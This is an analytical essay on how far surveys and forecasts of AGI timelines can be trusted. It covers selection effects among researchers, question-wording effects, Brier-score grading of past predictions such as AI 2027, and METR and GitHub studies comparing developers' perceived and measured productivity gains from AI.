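Comparing the survey rounds tests the selection objection better than any single round does. Between 2022 and 2023 the even-odds date moved from 2060 to 2047. Selection can explain why a group is optimistic, but it has trouble explaining a 13-year shift in about 15 months. In 2023 the organisers invited only people who had published in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so hardly any of them can have entered the field because of it. The organisers also expanded from two venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. Researchers mostly seem to have changed their minds, though the survey can't show whether they did so because of evidence or a general mood.

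Asking the same people again removes the problem of changing membership. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with 49 researchers who had already answered in 2016. Their even-odds date moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant. The result gives no sign that three more years in the field make people believe in AGI more strongly. In the main part of the same study, 524 of 2,652 invited conference authors responded, and the 289 whose forecasts went into the estimate gave an even-odds date of 2060. The study's definition was somewhat easier to meet, as it required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.

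The dates have also moved in both directions since the early 2010s. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a 2012–2013 poll of four groups of experts, one of which came from conferences on AGI. The median answer was between 2040 and 2050. The broader surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022 all gave dates around 2060, and the next two returned to the 2040s. The early poll's sample was more heavily selected, which was a good reason to dismiss it in 2013, but its dates nearly match those of the latest broad survey.

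### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents about "full automation of labor" instead of about tasks. It defined this as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The table gives the year by which each round's respondents saw a 50% chance.

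| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. And before answering the main question about occupations, people had to make forecasts for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard case in mind.

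Other explanations don't fit the question's wording very well. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, suggests that respondents may imagine humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, though it also considers that they weren't thinking carefully. The instruction about juries should have excluded priests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that was, by its own account, drafted mostly by language models, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question excluded deployment. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, in which case it would be part of the explanation.

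A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half how likely it was to be reached within 10, 20 or 40 years. In 2023, the first question produced a forecast of 17 years until high-level machine intelligence, and the second produced 34. The first question also produced shorter timelines in 2016 and 2022, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that it made them 57% shorter. The published dates combine the answers from both halves.

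Switching between two nearly equivalent questions moved the answer by 69 years in 2023, while AI Impacts thought that selection between AGI researchers and their colleagues could account for two decades at most. For anyone who wants to know when AGI will come, this is a worse problem than the one critics complain about. Many researchers seem to have no settled date in mind and to work one out when asked, starting from whatever the question suggests. Believers and sceptics can therefore accurately quote very different dates from the latest survey, 2042 and 2098 respectively.

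The direction of change is more reliable than the dates. The dates in both columns of the table have moved earlier in each round since 2022. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 for occupations. Specialists presumably know their own area better than AGI, so this mildly supports the earlier dates, although the calculation assumes that progress continues at the same pace.

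### Doubts about the current methods

Sceptics often cite a different survey. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, polled the wider community for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 475 people responded, most of them academics. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

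This result is about a method rather than a date, so it would be consistent with AGI in 2028 if somebody finds the missing idea in 2027. A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers think this way. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Just over 22% said that AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years and a further 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have said both that AGI exists or will arrive within five years and that it requires a breakthrough. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. A few may have said that AGI already exists and still needs a breakthrough,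 which is hard to make sense of. Only about 4% thought AGI impossible.

The poll had 103 respondents, so each of these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points, and it isn't a good guide to how many researchers think AGI has arrived. But it is enough to show that believing current methods won't produce AGI is different from believing AGI won't come soon. People who quote the 76% tend to treat these as the same opinion.

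Selection applies to the AAAI poll too. Many academics have built careers on approaches other than scaling, and few universities could afford to train the largest models. Someone who believed in 2020 that scale was all that mattered had good reason to leave for a company. If many did so, the people who remained would be unusually doubtful about scaling even if they knew nothing that the leavers didn't, just like the 750 in the example. The 76% might still be right, but a critic who discounts the views of company staff because of selection should discount this poll somewhat too.

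### Forecasters who came from elsewhere

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, which had more than 300 members when it began in 2025. FRI also asks many of the same questions of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. It selected them for their accuracy on other subjects, so they are the closest available group to informed people who didn't come to AI because they believed in it.

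In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI reports what experts and superforecasters thought in April and May of that year. Its definition of AGI is very strict, though limited to mainly non-physical occupations. A system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every one of them. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

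People who quote the 2050 figure easily lose the condition attached to it. If there's an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the date with even odds comes later. (Medians from many people don't combine exactly like this, but the direction is right.)

The superforecasters' date is three years earlier than the experts'. This counts against the selection objection, because if enthusiasm for AI were pulling the experts' dates forward, we would expect the experts to give the earlier date. The superforecasters may have read the same reports and absorbed the experts' views, so they aren't entirely independent. They also disagree with the executives at least as much as the experts do. A median in the late 2040s doesn't support the claim that AGI is already here, at least under this definition.

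An earlier FRI question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and outcompetes any human software engineer. FRI asked experts what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that reality most closely matched each scenario. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, but FRI at first reported these figures as the chances experts gave the scenarios themselves.

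The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ widely from the chance she gives that scenario. Suppose she is certain that 2030 will look moderate to 77% of the panel and rapid to the other 23%. She would answer 23% for the rapid scenario, though she gives it no chance of being the majority's choice. A scenario can also be the one that "most closely matched" reality without its events having happened. Critics pointed this out, and FRI rewrote the sentence in its report. One forecaster who took the survey admitted that he, too, had misremembered the question as being about the chance of each scenario.

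The critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress, with AI doing a fair amount of the work of software engineers and research assistants and occasionally finding new solutions to difficult problems. Experts who expected less had no option that matched their view. Defenders replied that respondents gave the slow scenario little weight, so the lack of a slower option can't have been a problem for most of them. This reply is weak, because we can't tell from people's answers to one question how they would have answered a different one. FRI could have found out by giving some panelists a fourth option, much as AI Impacts randomly varies the wording of its questions.

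The 2050 estimate has a milder version of the same feature, since it is a forecast of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If panelists raise their standards with each new model, that date will keep moving later no matter what the machines can do.

### What company staff know and what they want

Broad surveys reduce selection effects by including people who have never seen an unreleased model, some of whom follow even the public models only loosely. As 80,000 Hours notes, a researcher can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. If the important evidence is inside a few companies, a poll that gives every researcher one vote will barely reflect it. Suppose 950 researchers say 40 years, and another 50, who have seen something decisive, say five. The average is still a little over 38, so anyone reading the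 survey would conclude that nothing had happened.

Polling insiders brings back the original problem. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared staff at Anthropic, where they did the research, with adults in the United States. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff and 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

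Selection could explain the difference, but so could the staff knowing more, or people liking to think well of the product their salary depends on. One result suggests that experience plays some role. Among the staff, 59% said that AI cut a task they thought it well suited for to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work. People who get that much out of a tool have a reason to expect more from it. But staff at an AI company probably do a lot of programming, which current models are especially good at, and experiments that compare such impressions with measurements give reasons for caution. The staff could be honest and well informed about their own jobs but still wrong about AGI if they are generalising from programming to all work.

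Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar split when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that AI would set off explosive growth by improving itself. The sample is small, so this split is only suggestive. Both groups agreed that such self-improvement was possible, and 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Sarma and colleagues observe that even within the same organisation, people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

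Company leaders have the best view of the next models and the strongest reasons to exaggerate. In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, they were saying that AGI would arrive in two to five years, whereas AI Impacts' respondents had just put high-level machine intelligence about 17 years away. This gap of 12 to 15 years is similar to the two decades in the old MIRI data, but the leaders rarely define AGI, and a looser definition could account for much of the gap. The leaders' recent record is better than a critic who attributes the gap to selection and fundraising would expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges them only slightly too optimistic over 18 months in which experts and superforecasters expected too little progress.

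These surveys cover only people who are already insiders, so none of them can separate what those people learned on the job from what they believed when they applied. A company could do so fairly cheaply by asking all new employees for their forecasts on their first day, before they had used any internal model, and again a year later, including those who had left in the meantime. If 91% of Anthropic's recruits already expected a Nobel-level discovery when they arrived, the figure would mostly reflect who applies. If 60% did and the rest came to expect one within a year, something inside the company changed their minds, though it might have been their colleagues rather than the models. Receptionists and accountants would be especially worth asking, since they're less likely to have taken the job because of a view about AGI.

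## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Past forecasts are a useful check on the complaint about selection, which is that people expect AGI soon mainly because enthusiasts join the field. If that is true, their earlier forecasts should usually have predicted faster progress than occurred, because enthusiasm can't make test results match a forecast.

A prediction can be checked this way only if it has a date and resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this claim "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin had said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems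 in a proof assistant as competently as he could. This definition is very narrow, but it made the prediction easy to grade as false.

Sometimes an outsider has to supply the criteria for checking a forecast. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* restates this prediction so that events could prove it right or wrong, and gives it a probability of about 6%. Its author credits Anthropic for making predictions at all, but wishes it had also predicted some of the steps along the way.

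### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score. For each event, the grader takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Milestone | Forecast | Occurred? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
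| Second | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Third | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Fourth | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.19. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time scores 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better. A third person, who says 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, also gets three milestones out of four right, but averages 0.25 because the one wrong forecast, made with certainty, scores 1 and the other three score 0.

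Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. But four milestones are far too few to show who is the better forecaster, and scores can be compared fairly only on the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others.

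### Sixty years of predictions

Hardly any of the older predictions about AI included probabilities, so researchers had to study them more crudely. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database, collected by MIRI, of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the prediction was a range. AI Impacts later used an edited version of the same data to estimate the effect of selection.

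The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between two predictions were common. Predictions most often put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They also tested a popular joke that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The predictions didn't fit that pattern, as only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

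The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

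Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group put AI more than 75 years away. He called the data extremely sparse, but thought that every group except the last still favoured 10 to 25 years. So most of the clustering remains after the correction, but the corrected data no longer support the claim that experts and non-experts give the same answers.

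If researchers in every decade predict AI in "about twenty years", another such prediction is very little evidence of when it will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala add that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like the rest. This similarity is weaker evidence against the rest than it may seem, because a prediction of AI in a hundred years could not have failed by 2012, however bad it was. The twenty-year pattern also doesn't quite fit today's claims that AGI is imminent, which predict it within one to five years.

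Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for why experts would be bad at predicting AGI has held up better than the comparison. People become good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who predict when AGI will arrive can't find out until it does. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that mostly takes effort and money, which people can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new insight, which they can't. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude reported solving in November 2026.

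### Near-term forecasts since 2022

Forecasts for the next year or two give people feedback. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later they said 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could perhaps do it in 2023 and definitely could by 2024, so the first forecast was at least three years too late. This is only one milestone, and 80,000 Hours chose it to illustrate a point, but the researchers also moved most of their other forecasts earlier between the two surveys.

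Forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute made similar mistakes. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on particular risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Both had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

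In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its newer panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. There were only 15 problems, though, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, which makes the advance look smaller. Still, a model reached within a few weeks a score that the median expert had expected to take five years.

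None of these groups consisted mainly of people who expected AGI soon. The 421 people who made forecasts for the website AI Digest around the end of 2024 are a better test of the complaint about selection, because half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

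| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
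| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey respondents were too optimistic about one benchmark and too pessimistic about two others, and they badly underestimated revenue. We wouldn't expect this pattern from people carried away by enthusiasm. Their FrontierMath forecast looks especially good because the best score was 2% when the survey opened, but some of them answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised it to 24%. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence, who took the same survey, found that her own forecasts had also been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

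The forecasters did worse on the questions about risk. AI Digest asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own rating of its models' danger in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The answers depended on OpenAI's own decisions, and nobody could score the fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category.

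Vague criteria make it hard even for conscientious forecasters to grade their own predictions. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster returns to his January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. During the summer he decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but when he looked more closely, he found this less clear.

### AI 2027

The best-known detailed forecast of imminent AGI is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI that takes over coding and then improves itself into superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland says that the dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when work on the scenario began. Lifland himself expected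 the coding milestone around 2030. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, that would therefore count against the scenario more than against his own forecast.

*AI 2027* included many numerical forecasts so that people could check them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, something expected to take two years would take about three. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

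In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace, with Kokotajlo using about 75%. If that pace continued, AI would reach the project's coding milestone in mid-2027, the point when the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up using AI for coding. The group also admits some clear misses. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which as far as the group knows hasn't happened, and the largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI.

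The forecasters graded their own predictions, and their choices affected the results. The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Giving equal weight to each individual prediction would have produced 75% or 84%, depending on whether they used the mean or the median. They rejected this method because about half of the predictions concerned computing power, which is a reasonable argument, and it left them with the less flattering figure. Progress on time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind it, depending on whether one uses their model's central path or the graph they originally published, which contained an error. For the August grading, they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction they had missed, so the change from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that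 AI sped up. They published their spreadsheets, so anyone can redo the calculation with different choices.

The overall percentage also hides the most important result. The scenario depends on AI making AI research much faster, and reality was furthest behind the forecast on that measure. A co-author, replying to an outside review in the newsletter Second Thoughts, explained that the grade was so low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. That is less damaging to the forecast than a stalled trend would be, but it still means the scenario started from too high an estimate.

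### Dates that move both ways

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part. Nearly 2,000 people have answered its question about AGI. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. 80,000 Hours reports that by February 2026 the forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and that both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. The question has four conditions, one of which requires general robotic skills. None requires a system to work on its own for long periods, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most office jobs.

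*AI 2027* also moved its dates later during 2025 and then slightly earlier in 2026. People who respond to evidence behave this way, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that believers always say "five years". The big shift before 2025 reflects less well on the forecasters. Someone who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so a good forecaster's changes should be about as likely to go one way as the other. If the median date moves almost forty years earlier in about five years, the news was extraordinary, the earlier forecasts were poor, or both.

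Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. The methods are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because nearly everyone involved saw ChatGPT come out and reads much of the same news. Sarma and colleagues also say the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell how reliable any of these methods are.

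### A sceptic's forecast for 2030

Sceptics make dated forecasts too. One wrote in April 2025 that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that it still wouldn't be imminent. The forecast has a clear date but lacks clear criteria. If a company declares AGI in 2029, people will argue about whether it has arrived, as they now argue about Astra. Whether AGI was imminent would be even harder to settle.

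The sceptic gave about a dozen reasons, and we can already check some of them. The first was that the best models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. That no longer supports the sceptic's case, because Astra has since scored at least 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series. The sceptic had said beforehand that a high score would show progress towards AGI, but that even 100% wouldn't show that a system was AGI.

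Another reason was that most experts and superforecasters put AGI closer to 50 or 100 years away than to 5 or 10. That is mostly no longer true in the latest surveys, though it still holds for AI Impacts' question about occupations. The claim that models were improving only slowly also looks weak after a year in which the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 41%.

Other reasons the sceptic gave have held up better. Most respondents in the AAAI and Cybernews polls doubted that current methods would be enough. Well-known people had made aggressive predictions that failed, and Musk's prediction for 2025 has since failed too. The sceptic also saw little effect on the productivity of firms that use AI. The AI companies' surprising revenue doesn't refute this, because a customer can pay for a tool without making more money from it. The sceptic also had a point, at least at the time, about how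 few self-driving cars were in use. Waymo said in August 2025 that it had about 2,000 cars in commercial service, while the US has some 280 million vehicles.

The forecast may still come true, even though some of the reasons for it have failed. In a similar post from later in 2025, the author put the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under 0.1%. If there's no AGI by then, this forecast will get a Brier score of almost 0, while a forecast of 10% will score 0.01. This one question will barely distinguish the two forecasts unless AGI arrives, in which case both will score badly.

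### From benchmarks to AGI

Epoch AI also compared the accuracy of forecasts for 2025 from people in the AI Digest survey who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily have been chance.

This makes sense if the groups disagree less about progress on benchmarks than about what that progress implies for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil's view doesn't require slow progress on benchmarks, because he thinks they are weaker evidence of how close AGI is. RE-Bench, for instance, is meant to measure research skill, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at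 once.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that models will pass every current benchmark by 2028. If that happens, one gives AGI an 80% chance of following by 2030 and the other gives it 5%. If both rule out AGI by 2030 otherwise, their overall probabilities are 72% and 4.5%. If the models do pass, both forecasters get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 for the benchmark forecast, but their probabilities of AGI rise to 80% and 5%, so they disagree slightly more than before.

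To learn which of them is right about AGI before it arrives, we would need questions on which they give different answers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found that people disagreed significantly about what certain test results would imply. With FRI, METR (2025) then asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much progress would speed up if models achieved various hypothetical results. This was only a small pilot, but answers like these can be tested once models achieve those results.

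In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a simpler question: when will a model succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more? The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. We should know fairly soon which group was closest. But success would show only that a model can do a day's programming, and Erdil could accept that without changing his date for AGI.

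## Experiments that compare insiders' impressions with measurements

Even people who use AI at work every day usually have to guess how much time it saves them, because they rarely do the same task both with and without it. The large time savings reported by most of the Anthropic staff in the survey are estimates of this kind. Some researchers have instead measured how long tasks take with and without AI, mostly in programming, where people adopted AI early and the work leaves detailed records.

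### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, developers could pick any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the developers recorded how long each job took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

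The coin flip matters because developers who choose when to use AI tend to use it where it helps most, so the jobs done with AI aren't comparable to the jobs done without it. Having developers list the jobs beforehand also matters, because AI often writes longer code and a researcher who counted lines could mistake the extra length for progress.

The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI and 110 without. The table applies the forecasts and the result to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

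| Whose estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics, forecast | 61 minutes |
| 54 experts in machine learning, forecast | 62 minutes |
| The developers, before starting | 76 minutes |
| The developers, after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the developers down by 19%, but they finished the study believing it had sped them up by 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the low end contradicts every average forecast in the table. METR had offered to pay the outside experts for accurate forecasts.

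The developers misjudged the effect of AI, although they could in principle have noticed their error, because the measured times came from their own records. They weren't bad at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which jobs would be long.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, so the developers had a lot of information the AI lacked. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

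The trial is good evidence that sincere people with first-hand experience can get even the direction of an effect wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about AI in general. Becker and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, or that later models would slow down the developers in the trial. Companies have since replaced the tools used in the trial several times, so we can't assume the 19% figure applies to the models of late 2026.

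### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to update the result, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) reports that jobs took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Jobs took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

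METR doesn't trust these numbers much, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take AI two hours and him twenty. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI.

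For example, suppose a developer has 100 jobs that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If she withholds 30 of those 40 from the study, the researchers see an average saving of about 11% on the rest. This selection effect is the opposite of the one in the surveys, because here the enthusiasts are missing from the sample. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers were benefiting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

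The refusals show that developers valued AI, but they don't prove that it had become a great help. Developers in the first trial also thought that AI was helping, and people can prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant. The blogger TFD (2026) used METR's data to check part of this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on jobs where developers had predicted a large benefit from AI, which suggests that they had some idea of where it would help. If the jobs they held back were similar to those with a large predicted benefit, the true average is higher than 6%, though perhaps not by a lot.

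People's own estimates are far higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and report the time saved accurately, even though the project had little need for a dashboard.

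METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR tentatively guesses that they remembered the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers to account for it, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey isn't a good guide to programmers as a whole, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

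### More code and not much more software

Honest overestimates could also arise because AI multiplies something other than what people care about. Two large studies of programmers support this explanation.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year using AI. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

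Other things changed at the company during that time, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for changes among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

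The developers don't seem to have inflated their numbers by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, but they say their checks don't show the value of the added code. The gain was concentrated in newer projects. In projects started before 2022, it was small and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's finding that AI was of little use to experts on large, mature projects.

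In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

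| What they counted | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer can correctly notice seventeen times as much code appearing on her screen and still be wrong to conclude that she is producing seventeen times as much software, because releases, the versions users can install, rose by only 30%.

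Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. If a stage depends equally on code and human checking, and the amount of checking stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by about 26%, and even unlimited code would raise it by practically the same amount. These numbers would change a great deal if AI could also do the checking.

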